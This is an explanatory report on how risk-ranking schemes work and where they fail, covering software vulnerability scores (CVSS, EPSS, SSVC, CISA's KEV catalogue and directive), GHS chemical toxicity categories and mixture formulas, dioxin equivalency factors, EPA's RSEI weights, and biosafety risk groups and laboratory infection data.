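None of these studies tested whether CVSS measures severity well. That would require checking whether, among flaws that attackers have used, those with higher scores led to larger losses. Counts of attacks aren't enough, because they leave out how much harm each attack did. Koscinski and colleagues call for better records of the actual effects on organisations and describe the lack of them as a significant barrier to research. FIRST's defence therefore explains why one test of CVSS is unfair, but it doesn't show that CVSS measures severity well.

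### EPSS: estimating the chance of an attack

FIRST also publishes a score designed to forecast attacks, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). It estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that somebody will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. According to Koscinski and colleagues, FIRST trains a machine-learning model on records of past attacks, using facts such as the vendor, the age of the flaw, words in its description, its CVSS answers, how much people mention it online and whether attack code is public. FIRST recalculates the scores every day, so a flaw's score can jump when someone publishes a working attack, while its CVSS base score stays the same.

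An EPSS score is a probability, so it is on a ratio scale, and FIRST can compare its forecasts with what happened. No comparable check exists for a CVSS score of 9.8. But EPSS doesn't account for how much harm an attack would do or for the defences in a particular network.

EPSS did poorly in the Microsoft comparison. Of the 13 flaws that attackers were known to have used, nine had an EPSS score below 0.1, one scored between 0.7 and 0.8, and three had no score yet. Koscinski and colleagues also checked all 1,226 flaws that the US government had listed as exploited by the time of the study, using each flaw's EPSS score at the start of every month before it joined the list. Only 19.9% had ever reached 0.5, 8.3% had ever reached 0.9, and 22.4% had never had a score.

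Koscinski and colleagues conclude that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor, which is partly fair. Someone who waits for an EPSS score above 50% before acting will usually act too late, and EPSS gives no warning about flaws it hasn't scored. Monthly readings could have missed a jump in the last days before a listing, although such a late warning has limited value.

However, 0.5 is a very demanding threshold for a rare event. A flaw with a steady 3% chance of attack in every 30-day period has roughly a 30% chance over a year, so many flaws with low monthly scores should end up on the list even if every forecast is accurate. A score of 0.08 may also be very high compared with other flaws' scores. A security team that can fix 50 flaws this month needs to know which 50 are the most likely targets, and EPSS could identify them well even if it scored none of them above 0.5. A fairer test would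 check how high EPSS ranked the flaws that were attacked.

Outsiders can only partly check EPSS, because FIRST publishes the general method and daily scores but not the model or the underlying data. EPSS's inputs include CVSS answers, so it may inherit some of the disagreements between human scorers.

### What happens when the systems disagree

Koscinski and colleagues also measured how much the four systems agreed. Besides CVSS and EPSS, they included a decision tree called SSVC and a research tool called the Exploitability Index, which predicts exploitation from a flaw's written description and the history of the affected product. They sorted the scores into bands and calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. No two systems had a kappa above 0.03, which is almost no agreement. Only five flaws ranked in the top 100 of all four systems.

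Some of this disagreement is expected, because a system that estimates damage should often differ from one that estimates the chance of attack. Dividing scores into bands of equal width also exaggerates the disagreement, because most EPSS scores are close to zero while most CVSS scores are well above the middle of the scale. The rank correlations, which ignore those differences in level, showed weak to moderate agreement between CVSS and EPSS. The disagreement still matters to a security team, because its repair list depends heavily on which system it uses.

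CVSS also gave so many flaws the same score that a request for its top 20 returned 198. EPSS had the opposite problem, with only four flaws in its three highest occupied bands.

One way to combine the systems is to multiply a flaw's EPSS probability by its CVSS score, which gives something like an expected loss. This would move severe flaws up the list but push down some milder ones that attackers are more likely to use. It would also treat CVSS scores as quantities, although they only rank flaws. Koscinski and colleagues advise against simply adding or averaging scores and suggest that organisations interpret them using their own knowledge of which machines matter.

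### A list of known attacks and a tree without a total

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes a simpler approach with its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, started in 2021. CISA adds a flaw when there is evidence that attackers have used it, and assigns no score that people could dispute. The list is also short enough to act on. It had 1,226 entries when Koscinski and colleagues used it, while they counted about 29,000 newly published flaws in 2024 alone.

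The catalogue lists a flaw only after somebody has suffered an attack that used it. Someone must also have noticed and reported the attack, so a flaw that isn't listed may still be dangerous. The catalogue doesn't distinguish a flaw that one group used once from one that criminals use every day. These weaknesses also affect research, because the Microsoft comparison used the catalogue as its record of what attackers had done.

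The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) gives up scores altogether. Spring and colleagues, the critics of the CVSS formula, designed it as a decision tree whose final answer is an action. CISA's version of the tree works in four steps:

1. The analyst decides whether there is no sign of exploitation, a public demonstration of an attack, or active exploitation.
2. The analyst decides whether an attacker could automate the early stages of an attack.
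3. The analyst decides whether a successful attack gives partial or total control of the software.
4. The organisation rates the effect on its mission and on public well-being as low, medium or high.

Each path through the tree ends in a recommendation. "Track" means the organisation can fix the flaw on its normal schedule, and a variant adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means fixing the flaw sooner than normal and involving supervisors. "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders.

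The tree's designers had to choose an action for each of the 36 possible combinations of answers. These choices are still value judgements, but anyone who objects to one can point to the path and propose a different action. With CVSS, they would have to argue about whether a constant should be 0.62 or 0.55, and changing it would alter the scores of thousands of other flaws. The tree also doesn't require anyone to decide how many units of damage equal one unit of ease of attack.

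SSVC gives up some uniformity for honesty, because the last answer depends on the organisation. Koscinski and colleagues ran the tree three times for each flaw, once for each possible rating in the final step. Five of the 13 exploited flaws ended up at Track when the rating was low, and all 13 ended up at Act when it was high. The designers intended this, since the same flaw can be trivial in an office printer and very serious in a hospital. However, two organisations can't compare their results without also comparing their assumptions.

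A small number of outcomes also makes ties unavoidable. With the final rating set to high, a request for the top 20 flaws returned 279. The comparison also doesn't show that SSVC can forecast attacks. The first step in its decision tree is to determine whether a flaw is under active exploitation, and the researchers used the KEV catalogue for this, so the answer was in effect one of the inputs.

### What changed in 2026

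Scoring every flaw by hand became harder as the number of flaws grew. On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped analysing every CVE, after submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Users who relied on NIST for a second opinion will more often have to accept someone else's score or produce their own. EPSS avoids this problem by computing scores automatically, although it still needs people to describe the flaws and record the attacks.

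On June 10, CISA issued BOD 26-04, a binding directive that requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off lower-risk ones (CISA, 2026). It combines two earlier sets of rules. One, from 2019, set deadlines by severity for systems that people can reach from the internet. The other created the KEV catalogue and ordered agencies to fix the flaws listed in it, so the government had already moved partway from severity to evidence of attacks.

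Deadlines now depend on four questions, which Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out:

- Is the vulnerable system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate all the steps needed to exploit it?
- Does a successful attack give partial or total control of the system?

None of the four questions uses a CVSS score. The last is a much coarser version of the CVSS damage metrics, with two possible answers instead of 27 combinations. The exposure question is about the agency's own system, whereas the CVSS attack vector describes how someone could reach the flaw in general. For example, a flaw that can be attacked over a network may be on a machine that nobody outside the building can reach.

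The directive's four questions have two possible answers each, and a table assigns a deadline to each of the 16 combinations. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* presents the table as a version of SSVC with four possible outcomes, but Tenable, which sells vulnerability-management software, counts five tiers. According to Tenable, the strictest rule applies when a flaw is in the catalogue and gives an attacker total control. The agency must then fix it within three days and carry out "forensic triage", an initial check for signs that someone has already broken in. That deadline applies even if the system isn't publicly exposed and the attack can't be automated.

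The new rules have the same weaknesses as the questions they combine. A flaw that attackers are secretly using gets a "no" on the catalogue question until somebody discovers the attacks, and a yes-or-no question about automation doesn't fit an attack that is mostly automatic. Scorers may well disagree about such cases, as they did about scope. CISA deals with this by publishing its own answers to three of the questions for every CVE, according to Tenable, and leaves each agency to work out only whether its systems are exposed. All the agencies therefore start from the same answers, but a second team of analysts might have answered differently.

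## How do chemical hazard schemes rank substances, and how stable are the ranks?

Software analysts rate a flaw by judgement, so much of their disagreement comes from how they read the questions. But chemical classification can start from a laboratory measurement. For poisons, the usual measurement is the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals in a test, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A lower LD50 means a more toxic chemical.

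### From a lethal dose to a label

The GHS sorts substances into five categories by their oral LD50. The table shows the limits and labels in the tenth edition (United Nations, 2023). The eleventh edition followed two years later and includes UNECE's *Acute toxicity* (2025) as a chapter.

| Category | LD50 by mouth (mg/kg) | Signal word and symbol | Hazard statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Danger, skull and crossbones | Fatal if swallowed |
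| 2 | Above 5, up to 50 | Danger, skull and crossbones | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Above 50, up to 300 | Danger, skull and crossbones | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Above 300, up to 2,000 | Warning, exclamation mark | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | Above 2,000, up to 5,000 | Warning, no symbol | May be harmful if swallowed |

The steps between categories are uneven. The upper limit rises tenfold from Category 1 to Category 2, six- or sevenfold at each of the next two steps, and only two and a half times at the last. Category 1 has no lower limit, so it includes both a substance with an LD50 of 4 and one a thousand times as toxic, with an LD50 of 0.004. Some of the limits have practical origins. The transport industry, for instance, was already using the Category 1 values to decide how to pack dangerous goods.

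The label is less specific than the category, because Categories 1 and 2 have the same symbol, signal word and hazard statement. The GHS also has separate limits for skin contact and inhalation. If a substance is toxic by more than one route, the label lists the hazard statement for each. The symbol and signal word follow the most severe category, so nobody has to decide how much a skin hazard counts relative to a swallowing hazard.

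### Adding up the ingredients of a mixture

Many products are mixtures. If someone has tested the whole mixture, its own LD50 determines the category. If not, the supplier may be able to infer the category from a similar mixture that someone has tested. Failing that, the supplier uses a formula:

100 / ATEmix = Σ (Cᵢ / ATEᵢ)

ATE stands for acute toxicity estimate, which is the LD50 or a substitute for it, and Cᵢ is the percentage of ingredient i in the mixture.

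Suppose a cleaning product is 10% ingredient A, with an LD50 of 20, and 90% ingredient B, with an LD50 of 1,000. A contributes 10/20, or 0.5, and B contributes 90/1,000, or 0.09. The sum is 0.59, and 100 divided by 0.59 is about 169, which puts the product in Category 3. Averaging the two LD50s by percentage would give 902, in Category 4, which understates the hazard because A supplies about 85% of the product's toxicity.

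The right-hand side of this formula is a weighted sum, like the danger-weighted score. The concentration takes the place of the success rate, and the weight is 1 divided by the LD50. An ingredient that is fifty times as toxic as another therefore gets fifty times the weight, and that ratio comes from measured LD50s.

When a supplier knows only an ingredient's category, the GHS provides a stand-in LD50: 0.5 for Category 1, 5 for Category 2, 100 for Category 3, 500 for Category 4 and 2,500 for Category 5. A gram of a Category 1 ingredient therefore counts 5,000 times as much as a gram of a Category 5 ingredient. Using the category numbers as weights, in reverse order, would give a ratio of 5.

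The stand-in values are deliberately set towards the bottom of each range, as a precaution. If the supplier of the cleaning product knew only that A is in Category 2 and B in Category 4, the sum would be 10/5 + 90/500, or 2.18, and the mixture's estimate would fall from 169 to about 46. The same product would move to Category 2, and its label would change from "Toxic if swallowed" to "Fatal if swallowed".

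The formula assumes that the ingredients don't strengthen or weaken each other's effects, which is sometimes false. Pesticide makers add piperonyl butoxide to some insecticides because it blocks the enzymes that insects use to break down the active ingredient. Its own toxicity is low, so an additive formula would give it a small weight even though it makes the active ingredient more potent. A test on the whole mixture could detect such an interaction, which is one good reason for the GHS to put whole-mixture data first.

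A related problem is that suppliers normally leave ingredients below 1% out of the calculation. A mixture of water and 0.9% of a poison with an LD50 of 0.4 has an estimate of about 44, which puts it in Category 2. Under the GHS, suppliers should therefore include a smaller ingredient if they have reason to think it matters, especially if it is in Category 1 or 2.

### What happens when someone repeats the rat study

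Two studies of the same chemical can give different LD50 values, even though an LD50 looks more objective than an analyst's rating. For *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies* (2022), Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues collected 5,826 LD50 values from rats dosed by mouth, covering 1,885 chemicals with at least two different values each. To compare categories, they added studies that reported only a range or a limit, which brought the total to 7,574 results for 2,441 chemicals.

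For a typical chemical, the values were fairly close. Karmaus and colleagues put the margin of uncertainty at a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. A chemical with an LD50 of 5 would have a range of 2.9 to 8.7, which crosses the boundary between Categories 1 and 2. The values for a few chemicals varied far more. Two studies of iridium tetrachloride gave LD50s of 4.67 and 1,560, so one result would put it in Category 1 and the other in Category 4.

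Of the 2,441 chemicals, 969 (about 40%) had results in more than one GHS category. Of these, 33 had results in three categories and two had results in four. The next table shows Karmaus and colleagues' calculations of how often a repeat study agreed.

| Category in one study | Same category in another study | Most common different result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | Category 2 (34.9%) |
| 2 | 48.9% | Category 3 (33.2%) |
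| 3 | 61.9% | Category 4 (28.9%) |
| 4 | 66.1% | Category 5 (21.8%) |
| 5 | 75.0% | Category 4 (23.8%) |

These percentages overstate agreement. For each category, the researchers took every chemical that had been placed there at least once and calculated the share of all its results that fell in that category. That share includes the result that put the chemical there, so a chemical with two studies that disagree counts as 50% agreement. Setting aside one result per chemical would lower the figure for Category 1 from 53% to about 36% and for Category 2 from 49% to about 31%.

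The way the researchers handled duplicates works in the opposite direction. Chemical databases often contain copies of the same study, so the researchers kept only one of each identical value for a chemical. If three separate laboratories had found an LD50 above 2,000, their results would have become a single entry, and the data would no longer have shown that they agreed. This probably affects mild chemicals most, since laboratories often stop testing at a fixed limit. The true rate of agreement is therefore uncertain, but for the two most toxic categories it may well be below half.

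Karmaus and colleagues found no pattern in the chemicals' uses, structures or physical properties. They concluded that the variation probably comes from the animals or from differences in how laboratories run the test. Their records didn't include details such as the rats' strain, sex or age, which can matter a great deal. In one study they cite, the LD50 of the dioxin TCDD was between 9.8 and 17.7 micrograms per kilogram in one strain of rat and above 7,200 in another, more than 400 times as high.

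Even so, the test separates very toxic chemicals from mild ones quite well. The LD50s in the collection span a 500,000-fold range, from 0.02 to 10,000, so an error of less than twofold is small by comparison. The categories are much less reliable than the overall order, because many chemicals are close enough to a category limit for a modest error to move them across it. A user comparing two chemicals would usually do better with the LD50s and their margins of error than with the categories.

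### One substance, several labels

Countries can also classify the same substance differently even when they agree on its LD50. Adopting the GHS is voluntary, and governments implement its revisions at different times (National Law Review, *EU CLP Update*, 2026). On August 17, 2026, the European Commission announced a proposal to bring parts of revisions eight to eleven into EU law.

Governments also choose which categories to use. The EU has only four categories for acute toxicity by mouth and stops at an LD50 of 2,000, according to REACH Online's *Criteria for classification of substances as acutely toxic*. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has its own four-category scheme, which Karmaus and colleagues compare with the GHS. The table applies the three sets of limits to four imaginary substances.

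| LD50 by mouth (mg/kg) | All five GHS categories | EU | EPA scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | I |
| 40 | 2 | 2 | I |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | II |
| 3,000 | 5 | No category | III |

In a country that uses the whole GHS scale, the last substance needs a label with "Warning" and "May be harmful if swallowed". In the EU it needs no label for acute oral toxicity. Each of the EPA's category limits is ten times the one before, so its scheme puts the substances with LD50s of 4 and 40 in the same category, while the GHS separates them. These differences come from choices about how much toxicity is worth a warning and how finely to divide it, not from errors about the chemistry, so another rat study can't settle them.

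### Cancer groups rank the evidence

A chemical scheme can also rank something other than toxicity. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), sorts possible causes of cancer by the strength of the evidence that they cause it. In 2015, IARC put processed meat in Group 1, alongside tobacco smoking and asbestos, after finding convincing evidence that it causes bowel cancer. WHO's *Cancer* (2015) explains that being in the same group doesn't mean the three are equally dangerous.

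WHO cites estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat, compared with about a million from tobacco. These totals depend on how many people smoke or eat processed meat, so they don't measure potency either, but they show how widely the harm can differ between substances in the same group.

IARC put red meat in a lower group than processed meat because the evidence that it causes cancer was weaker. If the link is real, diets high in red meat could cause about 50,000 cancer deaths a year, more than the estimate for processed meat. Processed meat would then be in the higher group despite causing fewer estimated deaths.

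An IARC group is useful for knowing how strong the evidence is, but it would make a poor weight because it doesn't measure how much harm a substance does. Processed meat and tobacco would count equally, and a new study could increase a substance's weight without the substance becoming any more dangerous.

### Weighting dioxins against a reference compound

Dioxins are toxic by-products of burning and of some industrial processes. People are usually exposed to a mixture of dioxins and related compounds, which differ widely in potency. Scientists combine them into a single total in four steps:

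1. They give TCDD, the most potent of the group, a toxic equivalency factor (TEF) of 1.
2. They give every other compound a factor that expresses its potency relative to TCDD. A compound that is a tenth as potent gets 0.1.
3. They multiply the amount of each compound in a sample by its factor.
4. They add up the results to get a total in "toxic equivalents", which is the amount of TCDD that should have the same effect.

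Suppose a piece of fish contains 2 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of TCDD, 50 of a compound with a factor of 0.1 and 1,000 of a compound with a factor of 0.001. Multiplying each amount by its factor gives 2, 5 and 1, for a total of 8. The fish contains 1,052 picograms of dioxins but should be about as toxic as fish with 8 picograms of TCDD alone. The compound that makes up 95% of the weight contributes an eighth of the total.

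This is close to what a danger-weighted score is meant to do, and the total has a clear meaning because TCDD provides a natural unit. But *Relative Effect Potency Estimates of Dioxin-like Activity* sets out two conditions for using the method. The compounds must cause harm through the same mechanism, in this case a protein in cells called the aryl hydrocarbon receptor, and their effects must add up. The total leaves out any harm a compound causes in another way.

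The factors are also less exact than the arithmetic makes them appear. EPA's *Technical Appendix A* (2024) describes them as consensus estimates based on expert judgement of the available data. WHO's experts produced their first set in 1993, and since 1998 there have been separate factors for mammals, birds and fish, according to *Evaluation of relative effect potencies (REPs) for dioxin-like compounds*. A contaminated pond can therefore have different totals for the mammals, birds and fish that feed there.

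WHO re-evaluated the factors in 2022. Such a revision can change a sample's total even when the sample stays the same. If the experts raised the factor of 0.1 in the example to 0.3, the total for the fish would rise from 8 to 18. Anyone comparing results from different years has to check that they use the same factors.

The large difference between rat strains doesn't necessarily make a factor unreliable, because the factor is a ratio between two compounds. It stays the same if one strain is 400 times as sensitive as another to both compounds, but becomes unreliable if that strain is 400 times as sensitive to TCDD and only ten times as sensitive to the other compound.

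### Adding up pollution from unrelated chemicals

The EPA's Risk-Screening Environmental Indicators (RSEI) model goes further by adding up chemicals that have no mechanism in common. It uses the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), in which US facilities report how much they release of each chemical on a list. EPA's *RSEI Toxicity-Data and Calculations* describes how each chemical gets its weight. For chemicals that people swallow, for example in drinking water, the calculation works like this:

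1. For harms other than cancer, the EPA starts from the reference dose, a daily amount that people can probably take in for life without appreciable harm. The weight is 1 divided by this dose, so a reference dose of 0.001 mg/kg gives a weight of 1,000.
2. For cancer, it starts from the slope factor, a high-end estimate of how much each additional mg/kg per day raises a person's lifetime risk. The weight is the slope factor divided by one millionth, so a slope factor of 0.05 gives a weight of 50,000.
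3. If a chemical has both weights, the EPA uses the higher one.
4. It multiplies the pounds released by the weight. The result is called RSEI Hazard, and the EPA can add it up over the chemicals from a factory, an industry or the whole country.

The weights for inhaled chemicals use the same idea, with an adjustment for an adult's body weight and breathing rate.

Suppose Factory A releases a million pounds of a solvent with a weight of 0.5, and Factory B releases 100 pounds of the chemical with a weight of 50,000. Multiplying pounds by weight gives a hazard of 500,000 for A and 5,000,000 for B, so B's hazard is ten times A's even though A releases 10,000 times as many pounds.

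That result depends on how the EPA compares cancer with other harms. Under its formulas, taking in the reference dose of one chemical counts the same as taking in enough of another to raise lifetime cancer risk by one in a million. The EPA calls that figure arbitrary. If it had chosen one in 100,000, every cancer weight would be a tenth as large, Factory B's hazard would fall to 500,000, and the two factories would tie.

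The EPA also divides the cancer weight by 10 if a chemical is only a possible carcinogen, with weaker evidence than for known and probable ones. It took the factor of 10 from scientific peer review but describes it, too, as arbitrary. The adjustment mixes strength of evidence, which IARC ranks, into a number that otherwise measures potency. This is reasonable for a regulator that has to act under uncertainty, but it means a proven, fairly weak carcinogen can have the same weight as a possible carcinogen that would be ten times as potent.

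The weights leave out severity, which is their biggest gap. Each is based on whichever harm appears at the lowest dose, so in EPA's example, liver toxicity counts the same as damage to the nervous system. A high weight means that a small dose is enough to cause harm, and that harm may be mild. RSEI is a precedent for adding up different chemicals, but it doesn't show how to weigh one kind of injury against a worse one.

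A second measure, the RSEI Score, also includes estimates of where a chemical goes after release and how many people are exposed to it, so it comes closer to measuring risk. EPA cautions that neither number measures the actual level of harm, and recommends using both only for comparisons.

### How weighting changes who looks worst

The choice of measure changes the ranking almost completely. EPA's *TRI National Analysis* lists the top chemicals released in 2015 in three ways.

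| Rank | By pounds released | By RSEI Hazard | By RSEI Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nitrate compounds | Chromium and compounds | Chromium and compounds |
| 2 | Methanol | Cobalt and compounds | Nickel and compounds |
| 3 | Ammonia | Arsenic and compounds | Cobalt and compounds |

None of the top three chemicals by pounds is in the top three on either weighted measure. Weighting would therefore tend to lower the rank of a factory that releases a lot of methanol and raise the rank of a metal plater that releases a little chromium.

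Industry rankings can also shift for reasons unrelated to toxicity. Metal mining accounted for 44% of all pounds released in 2019 (1.49 billion out of 3.40 billion), according to EPA's *TRI National Analysis 2019* (2021). Mines disposed of most of this waste on their own land. The RSEI Score covers releases to air and water, so it leaves out most of the industry's waste, however toxic it is.

Weighting also changes the trend. EPA's *Hazard trend* (2021) reports that pounds released fell by 40% between 2007 and 2019, while RSEI Hazard fell by 66%. The drop in hazard from 2008 to 2009 was mainly due to three facilities that released much less chromium into the air, so the steeper fall may not mean that facilities in general cut the more toxic chemicals faster than the rest. When weights differ by factors of thousands, a few items can dominate a national total, and an error in one of them changes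 that total far more than an error in the others.

### Substances that nobody has tested

All these schemes need data, and many decisions depend on how they treat substances that lack it. In the GHS, the United Nations calls a substance "not classified" if the evidence shows low toxicity and "classification not possible" if there isn't enough evidence to decide. Neither result gives the substance a category, so someone who finds no toxicity warning on the container can't tell which applies. The chapter on skin damage also warns that a lack of reported accidents doesn't show that a substance is safe, because nobody usually knows how many people were exposed to it.

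The GHS requires more disclosure for mixtures. If an ingredient with no usable data makes up at least 1% of a mixture, the supplier has to state what percentage of the mixture has unknown toxicity. But national authorities may allow this statement to appear only on the safety data sheet, a technical document that a customer may never read.

The mixture formula also treats ingredients of unknown toxicity in two ways. If they make up 10% of the mixture or less, they add nothing to the sum, which amounts to assuming they are harmless. Above 10%, the supplier subtracts their percentage from the 100 at the top of the formula, which amounts to assuming they are as toxic, on average, as the rest of the mixture.

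For example, a mixture might be 10% an ingredient with an LD50 of 40, 40% water and 50% unknown. The known ingredient contributes 10/40, or 0.25. Without the correction, the estimate would be 100/0.25, or 400, which is in Category 4. With it, the estimate is 50/0.25, or 200, which is in Category 3. The correction is sensible, but it can still underestimate the mixture's toxicity if an unknown ingredient is much more toxic than the known ones.

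If the EPA has no weight for breathing in a chemical, RSEI's main measures use the weight for swallowing it, and vice versa. Its separate cancer measures don't do this, so a chemical with no cancer weight for the relevant route gets a cancer score of zero, the same as if the EPA had shown that it doesn't cause cancer. A company that replaces a well-studied carcinogen with a similar but untested chemical could therefore improve its cancer score without making anyone safer.

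For most groups of related chemicals, such as the glycol ethers, facilities don't have to report which member they released. The EPA then usually gives the whole group the weight of its most toxic member, but it makes exceptions where it knows more. It assumes that polycyclic aromatic compounds as a group are 18% as toxic as their most toxic member, based on information about which compounds are usually present. If a facility's breakdown of its dioxin releases is missing or invalid, the EPA uses the average for its industry.

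Assuming the worst avoids treating missing data as a sign of safety, but it can overstate a group's danger. EPA acknowledges that the actual risk from such a group would be no higher than the modelled risk and may be lower. The assumption also hides differences between polluters, since a factory that releases only the mildest glycol ether gets the same weight per pound as one that releases the most toxic.

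## What do biosafety risk groups rank, and how well do they guide precautions?

Biosafety risk groups are four classes for pathogens. Experts place a microbe in the class whose short definition best fits what they know about it, rather than relying on a measurement like the LD50.

### Four groups and three criteria

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) publishes one set of risk group definitions in its guidelines for research with engineered genetic material. WHO wrote another set for its 2004 laboratory manual and reprinted it in a footnote to its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020).

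| Group | NIH definition | WHO definition (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No known link to disease in healthy adults | Unlikely to make people or animals ill |
| 2 | Disease is rarely serious, and prevention or treatment often exists | Can cause disease but is unlikely to be a serious hazard; treatment and prevention exist, and spread is limited |
| 3 | Disease is serious or lethal, and prevention or treatment may exist | Usually causes serious disease but doesn't normally pass between individuals; treatment and prevention exist |
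| 4 | Disease is likely to be serious or lethal, and there is usually no prevention or treatment | Usually causes serious disease and passes easily between individuals; there is usually no treatment or prevention |

NIH's definitions leave out contagion. WHO's include it, but some diseases then don't fit any group. Tuberculosis, for example, is a serious disease that spreads through the air from person to person, which points to WHO's Group 4, but it is usually curable, which points to Group 3. Regulators generally put it in Group 3, in effect giving the cure more weight than the contagion.

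Such conflicts are unavoidable, because even if severity, spread and treatment each had only two levels, there would be eight combinations to fit into four groups. Somebody has to decide how much a vaccine offsets a high death rate. CVSS handles such trade-offs with published constants that critics can challenge, but with risk groups experts make them by judgement, so they are harder to see.

NIH also bases its risk groups on how microbes affect healthy adults, and doesn't adjust them for people who are pregnant, have weakened immunity or take certain medicines. A Group 2 microbe may therefore be much more dangerous to one laboratory worker than to another.

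### Risk groups for microbes, biosafety levels for work

A **biosafety level** is a set of precautions for laboratory work, including working practices, safety equipment and the design of the building. There are four levels, with Level 4 the strictest, and Anthropic later borrowed the idea for its AI Safety Levels. Risk groups are also numbered from 1 to 4, but a Group 3 microbe does not always need a Level 3 laboratory.

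NIH treats the group as a starting point. Its process for choosing precautions has roughly four steps:

1. The researcher looks up the microbe's risk group.
2. The researcher considers the particular strain. A strain more hazardous than the natural one may need a higher level, and a permanently weakened one may qualify for a lower level.
3. The researcher considers the work itself, including how much of the microbe it involves and how people might become exposed.
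4. For many experiments, a committee at the institution has to approve the assessment and the level, which may be the same as the group number, higher or lower.

NIH's advice on HIV shows how much the third step matters.

| Work with HIV | Precautions |
|---|---|
| Handling blood or tissue samples from patients | Level 2 |
| Producing research quantities, or doing work that may create droplets | A Level 2 laboratory with extra practices and equipment from Level 3 |
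| Working with industrial volumes | Level 3 |

The virus is the same in every row. NIH gives similar advice on the dengue viruses, which it puts in Group 2. Researchers may grow them at Level 2, but NIH recommends stricter containment for experiments that infect animals. A list that gave each microbe a single set of precautions would therefore be too strict for some work or too lax for other work.

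### Why WHO stopped matching groups to levels

Earlier editions of the WHO manual described both risk groups and biosafety levels. WHO now says this encouraged the mistaken belief that an agent's risk group corresponds directly to a biosafety level. The actual risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the people doing it. WHO's example is a vial of blood containing Ebola virus, which poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood.

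The 2020 edition asks each laboratory to assess its own work. Staff estimate how likely an exposure or release is and how bad the consequences would be, then look up the combination in a table. A severe but unlikely consequence counts as a medium risk, while a moderate but likely one counts as a high risk. Frequent exposure to a fairly harmful microbe can therefore call for more protection than a remote chance of exposure to a deadly one.

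If the risk is too high, the laboratory can add protection or change the procedure, for example by testing a sample for a virus's genetic material instead of growing the virus. If the risk group alone determined the biosafety level, changing the procedure would not affect the required level, because the microbe would still be in the same group.

Cost was another reason for the change. WHO wanted precautions that laboratories with little money or unreliable electricity could maintain. A poorly maintained high-containment laboratory may be less safe than a simpler one that works.

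The World Health Organization's laboratory biosafety manual replaces the four biosafety levels with core requirements for all laboratories, "heightened" measures for riskier work and "maximum containment" for the most dangerous. According to ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, the heightened measures cover the material on Levels 2 and 3, and maximum containment covers Level 4.

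The main drawback of this approach is inconsistency. WHO acknowledges that results may vary considerably between laboratories and countries, and NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process". Some of that variation is appropriate, since laboratories may differ in equipment and staff. But two committees could also assess identical facts differently, as security analysts did when they scored software flaws. A fixed list at least gives everyone the same starting point.

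### Countries that still use lists

Many regulators still list pathogens by risk group. An NIH appendix assigns named microbes to risk groups. European Union law lists biological agents in Groups 2 to 4 and sets a minimum level of containment for laboratory work with each group. Britain has its own Approved List, and Canadian law also lists pathogens by risk group. Laboratories can still assess their own work, but the lists limit how far an assessment can lower the precautions.

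Risk group lists disagree with each other. For example, NIH puts the anthrax bacterium in Group 2, while the EU puts it in Group 3. Both choices are defensible, because anthrax rarely passes from person to person and antibiotics can treat it, but inhaled anthrax is often fatal. The US government also regulates anthrax as a "select agent", a category for pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health. That category reflects worries about deliberate attack, so anthrax is in a fairly mild US class for laboratory accidents but a very serious one for security. WHO advises countries not to borrow each other's classifications, because local conditions differ and the borrowed precautions could be inadequate or excessive.

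### What laboratory infections can show

If the groups guide precautions well, laboratories should have few serious accidents with the most dangerous microbes. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) documents 309 infections among people working or studying in laboratories, drawn from 94 published reports. It also documents 16 incidents in which a pathogen escaped containment.

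| Risk group | Infections | Share of infections | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 251 | 81.2% | 3 |
| 3 | 39 | 12.6% | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.0% | 1 |
| 2 or 3, depending on the country | 12 | 3.9% | 0 |
| No group assigned | 4 | 1.3% | 0 |

*Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, caused 154 of the infections. Various kinds of *Brucella*, bacteria that people usually catch from animals, together caused 28. *Salmonella* Enteritidis caused 21, *Cryptosporidium* parasites 16 and vaccinia virus 13.

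A single outbreak among students and laboratory employees in 38 US states caused 109 of the *Salmonella* Typhimurium infections. Excluding it lowers Group 2's share of infections from 81% to 71%.

The deaths give some support to the groups as a ranking of severity. Eight of the 309 people died. Four deaths followed the 251 infections with Group 2 microbes, a death rate of about 1.6%. Of the 39 people infected with Group 3 microbes, two (about 5%) died, both of plague. Of the three people infected with a Group 4 virus, one died, of Ebola. The eighth death was from the agent of mad cow disease, and counting it in Group 3 would raise that group's death rate to about 8%. The death rate rises with the group number, as it should if the groups rank severity, but this pattern depends on very few deaths.

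Death rates also differed widely within Group 2. Three of the seven people infected with the meningitis bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* died, compared with one of the 154 infected with *Salmonella* Typhimurium. Both rates are probably too high, because journals are more likely to report a fatal infection than a mild one. Even so, a meningitis infection is far more likely to kill, and the group number doesn't reflect that.

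We can't tell from the infection counts which group is riskier to work with, because nobody knows how many people worked with each one. Group 2 caused about 6.4 times as many infections as Group 3, so the risk per person would be equal if 6.4 times as many people worked with Group 2. If 20 times as many did, Group 3 work would be about three times as risky per person. Blacksell and colleagues suggest that Group 2 may cause more infections because hospitals and teaching laboratories use these microbes so often, and because people may be less careful with them.

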